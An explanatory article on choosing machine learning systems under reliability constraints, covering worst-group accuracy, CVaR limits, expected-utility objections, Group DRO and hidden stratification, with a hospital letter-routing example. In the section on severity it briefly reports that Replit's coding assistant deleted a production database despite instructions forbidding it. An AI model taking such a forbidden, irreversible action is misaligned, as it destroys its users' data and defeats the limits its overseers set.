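# Reliability-constrained optimisation: trading average performance against rare failures when choosing machine learning systems

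## The selection problem and its constraints

Reliability-constrained optimisation is a method for choosing among systems whose average performance can hide rare or concentrated failures. The person choosing sets a minimum for average performance and a separate limit on some measure of bad outcomes, then takes the cheapest system that satisfies both. This approach comes from portfolio choice and engineering design. Machine learning needs it because a model that is right 94% of the time may make most of its errors on one kind of case, and nobody could tell this from the accuracy figure alone.

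Suppose a hospital wants software to read referral letters and send each one to the right clinic. Its candidate systems are the products it could buy and the different settings in which it could run each one. To compare them, it needs a loss, which is a number that is higher the worse a system does on one case. The crudest loss is 0 for a correctly routed letter and 1 for a misrouted one, and its average over many letters is the error rate. A finer loss would be the number of days by which a mistake delays the patient's appointment. The hospital measures losses on validation data, which are letters that the developers kept out of training and whose right destination the staff already know.

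The remaining terms describe where the bad outcomes sit. A group is a class of cases that the hospital names in advance, such as handwritten letters. A context is a condition of use: the same software may run in several hospitals, each with its own forms, specialities and share of handwriting. The tail is the worst part of the loss distribution. If the hospital lines up all its letters from the smallest loss to the largest, the tail is the last 1% or 5% of the line, whatever groups those letters belong to. (With a loss of only 0 or 1 the tail adds nothing to the error rate, so a limit on the tail needs a loss that varies in size.)

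### The constrained form

Write S for the set of candidates, c(s) for the cost of system s, P(s) for its average performance and R(s) for some measure of bad outcomes other than the average. The problem is then:

> minimise c(s) over all s in S, subject to P(s) ≥ p and R(s) ≤ r

The number p is the performance floor and r is the reliability limit. A system that satisfies both conditions is feasible. Under the selection rule, the hospital uses validation results to choose the feasible system with the lowest cost, and deploys it. Without the reliability limit, this is the ordinary practice of buying the cheapest product that is accurate enough. Cost can mean money, response time, energy or any other design objective. A hospital with a fixed budget could instead maximise average performance within that budget and the reliability limit, and most of what follows would still apply.

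Here are three invented candidates. Nine letters in ten are typed and one in ten is handwritten.

| System | Typed letters (90%) | Handwritten letters (10%) | Average accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 60% | 94.2% | 1 |
| B | 94% | 90% | 93.6% | 2 |
| C | 92% | 92% | 92.0% | 3 |

Of every 1,000 letters, A misroutes 58, including 40 of the 100 handwritten ones. B misroutes 64, but only 10 of them are handwritten. If the hospital requires an average accuracy of at least 93%, both systems qualify and it would choose A because A is cheaper. It would also choose A if it bought the system with the highest average accuracy.

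If the hospital also requires accuracy of at least 85% on whichever kind of letter the system handles worst (in the notation above, R is the worst-group error and r is 15%), A is ruled out and the answer becomes B. B costs one unit more than A, and its average accuracy is 0.6 points lower. Whether that trade is worthwhile is a separate question. If the hospital raises the worst-group minimum to 91%, B misses it by one point. C meets it, but C's average accuracy of 92% is below the floor, so no system is feasible.

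An empty feasible set is useful because it prevents the hospital from settling for the best product on the list without changing a number it wrote down beforehand. The hospital has to find another product, lower the floor to 92% and pay for C, relax the limit to 90%, or leave the letters with its staff.

The averages in the table also depend on the mix of letters. At a second hospital where one letter in five is handwritten, A's average falls to 90.4%, which is below the floor, while B's falls only to 93.2% and C's stays at 92%, even though the software and its accuracy on each kind of letter are unchanged. Deployers who expect to use one system in many places may therefore want a limit on the variation between contexts, even if they already know every group score.

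### Limits, weights and the frontier

A common alternative to a limit is to minimise a combined score, c(s) + λR(s). The deployer chooses the weight λ, which is the most extra cost they will accept to lower R by one unit. If R is the worst-group error in percentage points and we ignore the floor, the scores are 1 + 40λ for A, 2 + 10λ for B and 3 + 8λ for C. A scores lowest when λ is below 1/30, B when λ is between 1/30 and 1/2, and C when λ is above 1/2.

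This method suits a deployer who knows the exchange rate, perhaps because every misrouted letter takes a known amount of staff time to put right. Without a known rate, the method is awkward because a low enough cost can offset any error rate, so the hospital may end up with a system it would have refused outright. The calculation also always selects the system with the lowest total, even if every system on the list is poor.

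Some sensible choices also never minimise a weighted sum, whatever the weight. Suppose a system D costs 1.5 and scores 96% on typed letters and 70% on handwritten ones, for an average of 93.4%. Its total is 1.5 + 30λ, which is lower than A's only if λ is above 1/20 and lower than B's only if λ is below 1/40, so D never has the lowest total. Yet a hospital that needs at least 65% on handwritten letters and wants to pay as little as possible should buy D, and the constrained form selects it.

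If the designs form a continuous range and the problem is convex (roughly, a blend of two designs does at least as well as the same blend of their scores), then under mild conditions the two forms agree, in that every limit has a matching weight that leads to the same design. A short list of finished products is not a continuous range, so this result does not apply to it.

Solving the problem repeatedly with different worst-group limits shows which trade-offs are attainable. With candidates A, B and C and a floor of 93%, the lowest possible cost is 1 for limits up to 60% and 2 for limits above 60% and up to 90%. There is no solution for limits above 90%. Lowering the floor to 92% adds a solution at a cost of 3 for limits above 90% and up to 92%. A stricter limit can only remove systems from the feasible set, so the lowest cost never falls as the limit tightens. The resulting staircase is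 the problem's Pareto frontier, the set of options where improving one quantity means giving up some of another.

A hospital that requires 61% on handwriting gets B, which achieves 90%, so requiring 90% would cost no more. No system meets a requirement of 91%. It therefore seems wise to compute the staircase before fixing the limit, although the heights of the steps are estimates, and those for rare groups rest on few cases. In a validation set of 1,000 letters, the estimate for handwriting comes from only about 100.

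### Portfolio choice and engineering design

Two papers published in 1952 introduced the trade-off between an average and a measure of risk into the theory of investment. Markowitz (1952), in *Portfolio Selection*, began by rejecting the rule that an investor should maximise expected return. Under that rule the investor puts everything into the security with the highest expected return, and no diversified portfolio ever ranks above all the undiversified ones. Markowitz objected that diversification is both common and sensible. He also argued that an investor who followed the rule could not make the result nearly certain by spreading the money over several securities that share the highest expected return, because returns are too closely correlated for the law of large numbers to apply. Railway companies, for example, tend to do badly at the same time, so sixty railway securities protect an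 investor less than a mixture of industries would.

Markowitz proposed judging a portfolio by both its expected return E and its variance V. A portfolio is efficient if no other offers a smaller V for the same or greater E, or a greater E for the same or smaller V. The efficient portfolios form the frontier described in the previous section, with variance in place of R. The calculation does not determine a single best portfolio, so the investor chooses among the attainable combinations of E and V.

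As a measure of risk, variance rises with unexpectedly high returns as well as unexpectedly low ones. The other paper, A. D. Roy's "Safety First and the Holding of Assets" (*Econometrica*, Volume 20, Issue 3, July 1952), considers only the risk of low returns. Roy's investor minimises the probability that the return falls short of a target. According to *Risks and Rewards Minimizing Shortfall Probability*, Roy used Chebyshev's inequality to turn this aim into a workable criterion.

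If a return has mean m and standard deviation σ, and the target d is below m, then for any distribution the probability of a return at or below d is at most σ²/(m − d)². An investor who knows only m and σ can minimise this bound by maximising (m − d)/σ, the number of standard deviations between the mean and the target. The bound is loose because it holds for every distribution. When the target is two standard deviations below the mean, the bound allows a shortfall probability of 25%, while a normal distribution would give about 2.3%.

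Roy's original rule sets no floor on average return and doesn't weigh return against the risk of shortfall. In *Portfolio selection with limited downside risk*, Jansen and colleagues (2000) note that the problem becomes degenerate when the target is below the riskless rate of interest. The riskless asset then never falls short, so an investor who cares only about shortfall puts all the money there. In the hospital's case, caring only about failures leads to C, however much average performance is lost. The later version of safety first, which Jansen and colleagues connect with Arzac and Bawa's work of 1977, takes the constrained form, in which the investor maximises expected return subject to a constraint on downside risk.

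Engineers face a similar choice when they fix the shape of a part before they know the exact loads it will carry. A shape optimised for the expected load can perform much worse if the load changes slightly. Dapogny, Prando and Thibert (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Shape and Topology Optimization*, cite a case in which the best elastic microstructure for one load becomes the worst possible one after an infinitesimal change in that load. One remedy they survey is worst-case design, which minimises the highest cost over all disturbances up to some maximum size. It needs no probabilities, but it is often too pessimistic, because the engineer sacrifices ordinary performance to guard against something very unlikely. Engineers who do have probabilities can minimise the mean cost, its standard deviation or a weighted sum of the two. They can also constrain the probability of failure, meaning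 the probability that the cost exceeds a safety threshold.

A limit on failure probability does not account for how severe each failure is. Two beams that each exceed their permitted stress once in a thousand loadings satisfy the same limit, even if one exceeds it slightly and the other collapses. For this reason, Lee and Lee (2026), in *Risk-averse design optimization with CVaR constraints via multifidelity tail-region correction*, use conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst fraction of cases. They minimise a design objective such as mass, volume or cost, subject to a CVaR limit on each safety-related response, such as stress or displacement. Because each response has its own limit, a large margin on stress cannot make up for too much displacement.

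Much of their work goes into reducing the computation needed to check the constraint. Accurate simulations are slow and most simulated conditions fall outside the tail, so they fit a faster approximation and reserve the accurate simulations for the region that most affects CVaR. They still need those simulations because an approximation fitted to minimise average error can be good overall but wrong in the tail, which determines feasibility. On a ten-bar truss, a standard test structure, their method came close to the reference design with roughly 72 to 274 times fewer accurate simulations than the importance-sampling methods they compared it with. On an industrial suction valve, it reduced mass by 1.05% and the CVaR of two responses, bending and bulging, by 17.68% and 21.53%. Since both the objective and the tail improved, the original valve design cannot have been on the frontier. A deployer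 who starts from a poor design can therefore sometimes meet a tail limit without worsening the objective.

### A formulation for AI

Kriuk (2026) states the same kind of problem for AI systems in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, an independent monograph. Kriuk argues that progress between narrow and general AI should consist in systems that leave fewer decisions to people, so the objective, an unusual one, is to minimise a weighted count of hyperparameters. The term covers every value or structural choice that governs a system and that somebody fixes before the system processes the task. It includes default settings in a software library, since a person chose them. Each hyperparameter is weighted by how much it matters and how sensitive it is to the task.

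Definition 3.3 in the monograph states the problem as minimising this weighted count subject to a performance floor. Kriuk prefers a constraint to a weighted sum because performance below the floor is unacceptable however simple the system is, and improvements above it bring diminishing returns. Varying the floor traces the frontier between performance and simplicity. Definition 3.5 adds a minimum for some measure of reliability, on the grounds that a simple system with a good average and an occasional catastrophe is no better than a more complicated one that is adequate everywhere.

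The second condition changes which settings a designer may remove. In the hospital example, suppose that the costs 1, 2 and 3 count hand-set values, and that B is A with one extra threshold that staff adjust for handwritten letters. Removing the threshold turns B back into A, which lowers the count from 2 to 1 and raises average accuracy from 93.6% to 94.2%. The removal is a clear improvement under Definition 3.3, but it is not allowed under Definition 3.5 with a worst-group limit of 85%, because accuracy on handwriting falls from 90% to 60%.

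A setting that exists only to prevent rare failures will often do little for average performance, or slightly harm it, so a designer who watches only the average has no reason to keep it. The designer can still replace it with a value that the system works out for itself, but Kriuk then requires the designer to show that the replacement keeps the system reliable across the stated range of contexts, and matching the average is not enough. The replacement's own settings also count, so swapping one threshold for an automatic tuner with three settings would be a step backwards.

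The chapter containing this formulation argues for Definition 3.5 but doesn't test it in an experiment. Kriuk judges that the frontier between performance and simplicity is closer to shallow than steep, so that a designer could remove many settings with little loss of performance, but calls the evidence partial. That judgement is about average performance, and the threshold example suggests that the frontier could be much steeper once a reliability limit applies.

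The definition also does not specify how to measure reliability. Kriuk gives worst-case performance, performance in the tail and variance across contexts as examples. Variance would need its sign changed, because the definition requires a reliability score above a minimum and high variance is bad. A system can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Software that correctly routed 80% of every kind of letter in every hospital would have no variance across contexts, but it would still fall below the hospital's worst-group minimum of 85%.

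## The case for choosing on average performance

A hospital could accept everything in the letter-routing example and still see no need for a reliability limit. It could argue that the problem was the loss used to judge system A, which scored every misrouted letter as 1, so the average could not reflect which mistakes mattered. On this view, if the hospital had assigned larger losses to serious mistakes, the average would have weighted them properly and a reliability limit would have been unnecessary.

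### Expected utility and double counting

The argument rests on expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that if a person's preferences among gambles obey a few axioms, outcomes can be scored so that the person always prefers the gamble with the better average score. If the hospital is indifferent between one routine mistake, with a loss of 1, and a 1 in 500 chance of misrouting an urgent cancer referral, then misrouting the referral has a loss of 500, which already includes the hospital's dislike of rare disasters.

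Two other systems, E and F, have the same price. In every 10,000 letters, E misroutes 400 routine letters and one urgent one, for a total loss of 900. F misroutes 1,000 routine letters and no urgent ones, for a loss of 1,000. E has the lower average loss, but a limit that forbids urgent mistakes forces the hospital to choose F and accept 600 extra routine mistakes to prevent one urgent one. The limit double-counts the harm of the urgent mistake, which the hospital had already valued at 500. If the hospital thinks the exchange is worthwhile, it should raise the 500.

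The axiom that limits tend to violate is independence. If someone prefers X to Y, they should still prefer X when the same third outcome replaces both with the same probability. *Additive consistency of risk measures and its application to risk-averse routing* (2013) illustrates it with a driver who can take a route that always lasts 50 minutes or one that lasts 35 minutes with probability 0.8 and 100 minutes otherwise. Give this driver a limit, a chance of at most 10% of travelling for more than 90 minutes. The second route is faster on average (48 minutes) but breaks the limit. Suppose next that half of all journeys fall through before the driver sets off, whichever route was planned. The chance of a long journey by the second route drops to 10%, and the driver switches to it, although neither route has changed. In the same way, a system that exceeds a limit on its overall rate of serious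 failures can meet it once the hospital feeds it more easy letters. (A limit on accuracy within a group avoids this particular defect.)

People do violate the independence axiom, and decision theorists disagree about whether they are wrong to. *Formalizing Preferences Over Runtime Distributions* (2022) takes no side but argues that the axiom is reasonable for choosing among algorithms by their running time. Many known violations come from people trying to avoid the worst outcome, but a user who expects an answer within a second will stop the program after two seconds rather than wait a hundred years. This defence seems right for running time. It carries over only to deployers who can also limit their losses, which they cannot do if a system deletes a database that has no backup.

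### Precision and pooling

Average accuracy can also be estimated more precisely, because every validation case contributes to it. With 1,000 letters, the standard error of A's average accuracy is about 0.7 percentage points. B's accuracy on handwriting comes from only 100 letters and has a standard error of 3 points, so a hospital that requires at least 85% on handwriting may reject a system whose true accuracy is 90%.

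This advantage shrinks when the loss includes severity, as the expected-utility argument requires. System E's true average loss is 0.09 per letter, and more than half of that comes from urgent mistakes, which affect one letter in 10,000. A validation set of 1,000 letters has about a 90% chance of containing no urgent mistake, in which case the estimate is around 0.04. If the set contains one, the estimate is around 0.54. When disasters are this rare, 1,000 letters will not easily give the hospital a reliable estimate of an average that counts them at full weight.

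The pooling argument applies after deployment. If n letters have independent losses with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the total has mean nμ and standard deviation σ√n. The spread grows more slowly than the total, so over enough letters the hospital's annual loss is close to nμ. With 100,000 letters a year, E would make about ten urgent mistakes, give or take three. An organisation that bears all these losses can budget for them, much as an insurer does.

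This argument depends mainly on errors being independent between cases. If the errors on any two letters have correlation ρ, the variance of the average loss is σ²[(1 − ρ)/n + ρ], which never falls below ρσ². Over 100,000 independent letters, A's error rate would have a standard deviation of 0.07 percentage points around 5.8%. A correlation of only 0.01 raises this to 2.3 points, and adding more letters would barely reduce it. Errors are likely to be correlated when every hospital runs the same model, because one faulty update or redesigned form can affect them all. Markowitz made the same objection to relying on the law of large numbers for securities.

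Correlation does not change the expected total, nμ, so a deployer can ignore it if harm is proportional to the number of mistakes. It matters when harm grows faster than the number of mistakes. For example, a thousand misrouted letters in one week may overwhelm the clinics and delay everyone, and scoring validation letters one at a time will not reveal this risk.

Pooling also helps only whoever bears the pooled loss. Over ten referrals, a patient whose family doctor writes by hand can expect four mistakes, given A's 40% error rate on handwriting, while a patient whose doctor types can expect 0.2. The hospital's average of 5.8% applies to neither patient, and further referrals make the gap between them more certain. Compensation could close the gap if money can repair the harm.

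### Hard limits and the value of information

Critics of hard limits object first that a difference of one letter can make the hospital lose a great deal. If B routes 85 of the 100 handwritten letters correctly, it meets the limit. If it routes only 84 correctly, it fails, and the hospital has to buy something else or nothing. One letter can also change a choice based on a weighted sum, but only when the two systems have nearly equal totals, so the hospital loses little by choosing either one.

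Under a reliability constraint, free information can also make the decision-maker worse off. *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis* (Blau, 1974) gives an example from chance-constrained programming, which requires some condition to hold with at least a stated probability. In that example, both sample information and perfect information had negative value, and perfect information was worse.

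A hypothetical clinic shows the same pattern. It needs one nurse on nine days out of ten and ten nurses on the remaining day, and it schedules the fewest nurses that give it a 90% chance of having enough. Without a forecast, it can schedule one nurse every day. With a perfect forecast, it must schedule ten on each busy day, because one nurse would have no chance of being enough. Average staffing rises from 1 to 1.9. With an imperfect forecast that predicts a busy day 6% of the time, and is correct in half of those predictions, the average is 1.54. The forecasts are therefore worth −0.9 and −0.54 nurses a day.

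The clinic is better staffed on busy days, but the objective counts only nurses. Suppose it replaces the rule with a penalty equivalent to 20 nurses for each understaffed day. Its average daily loss is then 3 without a forecast and 1.9 with a perfect one, so the forecast is worth 1.1. Free information never has negative expected value for someone who minimises an average loss, provided they can ignore it. Pozzi, Malings and Minca (2020), in *Information avoidance and overvaluation under epistemic constraints*, prove this from the fact that the lowest attainable expected loss is a concave function of the decision-maker's beliefs. New evidence spreads those beliefs out without changing their mean, so by Jensen's inequality the lowest expected loss after seeing the evidence is, on average, no higher than before.

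They then consider an owner who must repair a structure whenever its probability of failure exceeds a threshold. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a repair costs 10, a failure costs the owner 100, the threshold is 5% and the current probability is 4%. Doing nothing has an expected cost of 4. A free inspection will revise the probability to either 7% or 1%, with equal chances. At 7% the owner must spend 10 on the repair, so the expected cost with the inspection is 5.5, and the owner would pay up to 1.5 to avoid it. If a failure costs society 200, the same inspection lowers society's expected cost from 8 to 6.

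Near the threshold, the owner can instead overvalue a test. At 5.1% the owner has to repair, and would pay well for a nearly worthless test that might bring the figure down to 4.9%. Pozzi and colleagues also cite an environmental clean-up project that limited its field sampling to reduce the chance of contradicting a computer model's prediction of success. A deployer whose AI system has just passed its reliability limit has a similar reason to stop testing. Whoever sets the limit can counter this by specifying the tests in advance.

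Blau's example started a long dispute. Charnes and Cooper, who had developed chance-constrained programming, complained in *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in "Stochastic Programming" and Bayesian Decision Analysis* (1975) that Blau only sketched the wider philosophical objections to it. Jagannathan later assigned a utility function to a chance-constrained problem and found that the anomaly in the value of information disappeared. LaValle objected in *Response to "Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models"* (1987) that the new problem was not equivalent to the old one, so Blau's example still held. Jagannathan, in *Response* (1987), offered a counterexample to the result LaValle relied on. Earlier, in *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* (1981), Hogan, Morris and Thompson had reviewed applications of the method, found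 little evidence that people used it with the necessary care, and called it "seriously deficient as a modeling technique". Charnes and Cooper (1983) replied that the critics' example contained an error, but Hogan and colleagues dismissed this as tangential.

Part of the difficulty is deciding when to compute the probability, which *Admissible Decision Rules for the E-Model of Chance-Constrained Programming* discusses at length. If the clinic's 90% rule applies over all days taken together, the clinic may ignore the forecast and keep one nurse, so having the forecast cannot make it worse off. But it then knowingly understaffs a busy day, and a manager who applied the rule afresh that morning would abandon the plan. *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation* (2022) describes the general problem, in which adding a probability constraint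 on the final state can force planners to reconsider their strategy at every stage. *Dynamic consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control problems* (2010) shows that planners can restore consistency by letting each decision depend on the whole probability distribution of the state as well as its current value, though the calculation is usually impractical.

These are good reasons to be careful about how a limit applies to new evidence. They are weaker reasons for using the average alone, because the clinic's anomaly disappeared only after the clinic assigned a loss to an understaffed day. A deployer who cannot assign that loss cannot calculate a complete average loss.

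### Severity and ruin

The averages that deployers use are rarely complete in this sense. Most evaluations of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by operating software tools) report accuracy, the share of tasks completed. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that accuracy treats a harmless formatting error and a deleted file as the same failure. One of its examples is Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it.

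Their own safety score does include severity. They multiply the probability that an agent violates a constraint by the average severity of its violations, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high severity, and subtract the result from one. The amount subtracted is an expected loss. Yet they keep the score out of their overall reliability average and treat any deterioration in safety as a breach of a hard constraint, because averaging could hide the risk from an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the other 1%.

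Someone who favours averages would say the problem is the weights. An agent with low-severity violations on 4% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as an agent with high-severity violations on 1%, so a high-severity violation counts only four times as much as a low-severity one. If a high-severity violation means a lost database, that ratio is far too low, and a ratio of 10,000 to one would separate the two agents without any constraint. This is a fair reply, but somebody has to choose the ratio, and the ranking of the agents may depend on it. A larger ratio also makes the average depend more on events too rare to show up in testing. On τ-bench, a simulated customer-service test, Rabanser and colleagues ran 26 tasks five times each under standard conditions. If those 130 attempts were independent, a failure that occurs once in 1,000 attempts would have an 88% chance of not appearing.

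Later successes also can't make up for some failures, because the failure ends the work. Suppose a company's agent G earns £1 per task, but each task carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error that costs £5,000 and closes the service. G averages about 50p per task, while a safer agent, H, averages 40p. Over 100,000 planned tasks, H earns £40,000. G lasts about 10,000 tasks on average and earns about £5,000. Expected utility theory can account for this by adding the lost future income to the cost of the error, which puts H ahead. But the lost income depends on how many tasks remain, and scoring tasks one at a time leaves that out.

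### When the average suffices

Average performance is therefore a sufficient criterion when the loss reflects how bad each outcome is and the validation data contain enough of the cases that contribute most to the average loss. The harm from one mistake must also depend little on how many others occur or who suffers them, and no single mistake must be able to end the activity. If the deployer cares about variation in the total loss, it also matters whether mistakes are independent.

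Human review can bring a deployment close to these conditions. If hospital staff check every routing decision the next morning, most mistakes cause a delay of about a day, and the error rate becomes a reasonable measure of loss. Rabanser and colleagues make a similar distinction between coding assistants, whose suggestions a person approves, and agents that act unattended. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful when a person approves its work but unacceptable when it acts unattended.

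In other cases, the loss itself is often hard to specify. Wets (1994), in *Challenges in Stochastic Programming*, accepts that in theory a utility function should reduce every such problem to an expectation, but finds that function often very hard to assess. A modeller may know from a contract, or from experience of what the public accepts, how often a system may fail, without knowing how much harm each failure does. Wets still wants the modeller to work out the cost that the limit implies. For one restricted class of linear problems, he shows that a probability constraint and a penalty for shortages lead to the same solution when the penalty matches the constraint's multiplier, which is the rate at which the lowest cost rises as the constraint tightens. The hospital can make a rougher version of this calculation for E and F by asking whether preventing one urgent mistake is worth 600 routine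 ones.

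## The case for a floor under the worst group

A hospital that cannot put a price on each mistake may still be able to name the kinds of letter it must not get badly wrong. It can then set a floor under the worst group, like the 85% minimum in the letter-routing example. Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert (2026), in *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization*, define worst-group accuracy in essentially this form:

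> WGA(s) = min over groups g of acc_g(s)

Here acc_g(s) is the share of cases in group g that system s gets right. Choosing the system with the highest value of the lowest acc_g(s) across groups applies the max-min criterion of the philosopher John Rawls, who judged social arrangements by how the worst-off fare under them. If we measure each group's average loss L_g(s) instead of its accuracy, the same idea becomes the minimax objective, which selects the system whose largest group loss is smallest.

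A floor is less strict than the minimax objective. Among the three letter-routing systems, the minimax objective selects C, while a floor of 85% allows either C or the cheaper B.

Worst-group accuracy can serve as a reported score, a selection rule or a training objective, and these uses need different data. As a reported score, it describes a finished system, and the evaluator needs group labels only on the test cases. For example, *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) reports a worst-group accuracy of 44.0% on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments that people have marked as toxic or harmless. The worst group was harmless comments that mention Black people, so the classifier wrongly flagged more than half of them. As a selection rule, worst-group accuracy ranks candidates on validation data. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020) used it this way in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for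 Group Shifts* to decide when to stop training each model in their main comparison. As a training objective, it changes the model itself, and the standard method needs a group label on every training case. A hospital that buys finished software can use worst-group accuracy only for reporting and selection.

### Waterbirds

Sagawa and colleagues also built the best-known illustration of the problem. For their Waterbirds dataset they cut birds out of one collection of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds from another. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds. In the training set they placed 95% of the waterbirds on an ocean or a lake and 95% of the landbirds in a forest, so the background almost gives the answer away. *ExMap* (2024) lists the number of training images in each group:

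| Group | Training images | Answer from background alone |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | right |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | wrong |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | wrong |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | right |

A classifier that used only the background would label 4,555 of the 4,795 images correctly, or 95%. Real models also rely on the background, though less heavily. A standard image network that Sagawa and colleagues trained in the ordinary way reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on its worst group. In *Fisher-Glass Learning*, a more recent classifier scored 97.3% on landbirds on land and 56.5% on waterbirds on land.

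As with the letters, the average depends on how common each group is. If the four groups became equally common, the background-only classifier's average accuracy would fall from 95% to 50%.

The same method works outside photography. Researchers choose an attribute they suspect is a misleading shortcut and make one group for each combination of that attribute and the correct answer. In a test of whether one sentence contradicts another, for instance, words such as "never" and "nobody" are common in the contradictory pairs. Sagawa and colleagues therefore put contradictions without such words in a separate group.

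### Group DRO, step by step

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) means minimising the average loss under the worst distribution in some stated set. In Group DRO the set consists of all mixtures of the named groups. Training starts with equal weights q_g on the groups and repeats four steps:

1. Compute the average loss L_g of the current model on each group.
2. Multiply each weight q_g by exp(ηL_g), where η sets how fast the weights react.
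3. Divide the weights by their sum, so that they again add up to 1.
4. Move the model's parameters a small step in the direction that most reduces the weighted loss Σ q_g L_g.

Suppose a model has one adjustable number, θ. Its loss is (θ − 1)² on typed letters and (θ − 3)² on handwritten ones, so the best setting is 1 for typed letters and 3 for handwritten ones. Training has reached θ = 1.5, where the losses are 0.25 and 2.25, and the weights are still equal. With η = 0.5, step 2 multiplies the typed weight by exp(0.125) = 1.13 and the handwritten weight by exp(1.125) = 3.08. Dividing the new weights by their sum gives 0.27 and 0.73.

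At θ = 1.5, the slope of the typed loss is 1 and the slope of the handwritten loss is −3, so the slope of the weighted loss is 0.27 × 1 + 0.73 × (−3) = −1.92. With a step size of 0.1, θ rises to 1.69, the handwritten loss falls to 1.71 and the typed loss rises to 0.48. In a dataset where nine letters in ten are typed, ordinary training would use fixed weights of 0.9 for typed letters and 0.1 for handwritten ones. The slope would then be +0.6, and θ would fall to 1.44. Ordinary training ends at θ = 1.2, where the typed loss is 0.04 and the handwritten loss is 3.24. The minimax solution is θ = 2, where both losses are 1.

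The weights compound, so a group that has done badly over many steps ends up with most of the weight, while one unlucky batch changes the weights only a little. Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier method, which picked the worst group at each step, was unstable in some settings. Their version draws one group at random at each step, updates only that group's weight, and then renormalises. Training this way takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training. If the loss is convex in the parameters, the average of the successive models approaches the minimax solution, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T steps.

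Weights fixed in advance, for instance in proportion to each group's rarity, may not protect the worst group, because rarity is a poor guide to difficulty and some rare groups are easy. In the convex case, some set of fixed weights does lead to the minimax solution, but nobody knows which set beforehand. Without convexity, there may be no such set. Sagawa and colleagues give an example with two data points in which the minimax solution has a worst loss of 0.6, while every choice of fixed weights leads to a model with a worst loss of 1. No weighted sum could select System D in the letter-routing example for the same reason.

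A large neural network can fit every training case perfectly, which leaves no badly served group in the training data for group DRO to give more weight. With such networks, group DRO needs stronger safeguards against overfitting than ordinary training does.

### What the floor guarantees

Supporters of the floor point out that people often know which groups matter. Sagawa and colleagues mention patient demographics, artefacts in medical images and differences between batches of biological samples. The alternative is to protect against every distribution within some distance of the training data, which can be too pessimistic for the same reason that worst-case design in engineering can be.

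Naming the groups also guarantees a limit on the average loss at a new hospital. If the hospital's letters are a mixture of the groups in proportions q_g, its average loss is Σ q_g L_g. This is a weighted average of the group losses, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. System B therefore misroutes between 6% and 10% of letters whatever the share of handwriting, while A misroutes between 2% and 40%. The hospital does not have to forecast the mix, but it does have to assume that the letters in each group resemble those in the validation data. The guarantee fails if its doctors write less legibly, or if it receives a kind of letter outside the listed groups.

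The measure is also easy to explain. A hospital board can debate "at least 85% on every kind of letter" without knowing any statistics. *WILDS* (2020), which collected datasets for testing how models perform under changed conditions, replaced an earlier composite score for CivilComments with worst-group accuracy for simplicity. *WILDS* acknowledges that the new score treats wrongly flagging a harmless comment and missing a toxic one as equally bad. A hospital could avoid this by setting a separate floor for each group, but it would then have to justify more numbers.

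### Missing labels

Group labels cost money, and *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues, 2022) points out that people may conceal their gender or race for privacy. The paper rejects guessing the missing labels, because a guess could misdescribe a person or reveal what they chose to hide.

Their own method uses whatever labels exist. Of all the ways to fill in the missing labels that agree with the known ones and roughly with the known group sizes, it trains the model against the one that gives the highest worst-group loss. If the true labels are among those possibilities, this loss is an upper bound on the true worst-group loss. With two groups, 10,000 training letters of which 1,000 have labels, and a tolerance of 7 percentage points on the group shares, their formula gives a probability of at least 98.5% that the true labels are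 included. The formula assumes that labels are missing at random, which is doubtful when people withhold them on purpose, although a wider tolerance helps.

*Just Train Twice* (2021) uses no group labels in training. It trains one model, then trains a second with extra weight on the cases the first got wrong. A deployer choosing among finished systems needs group labels only for the validation set, which is far smaller than the training set.

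Privacy rules can also limit how a developer uses labels it already has. Differential privacy, a formal standard of protection, caps how much any one person's record can change a model. This conflicts with Group DRO, which gives more weight to records from a small, badly served group. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues reconcile the two by drawing records from such groups more often and adjusting the cap to match, but warn that larger groups can still outweigh an extremely small one.

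### Hidden subgroups

A more serious objection is that a floor doesn't protect groups that nobody thought to name. A system that is 85% accurate on handwritten letters could still fail on every letter in a subgroup that makes up 15% of them, such as those written by one doctor.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes a case like this in a model that looks for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. The model's overall AUC, the probability that it gives a higher score to an X-ray with the condition than to one without it, was 0.87. A radiologist reviewing the model's errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. The AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. An untreated pneumothorax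 can be fatal, but the overall figure mostly described patients who were already receiving treatment, because 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain.

A hospital can ask experts to list such subgroups in advance, but the list is limited by the experts' understanding, and new treatments make it obsolete. It can have someone review the errors, as the radiologist did, but the reviewer may miss the pattern. Or it can have an algorithm cluster the cases by how the model represents them, then compare the clusters' error rates. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried clustering, 17% of the pneumothorax cases in a high-error cluster had drains, against 84% in a low-error cluster, so the method would have pointed a reviewer to the problem. However, it did not separate any subgroups of interest in X-rays of limbs.

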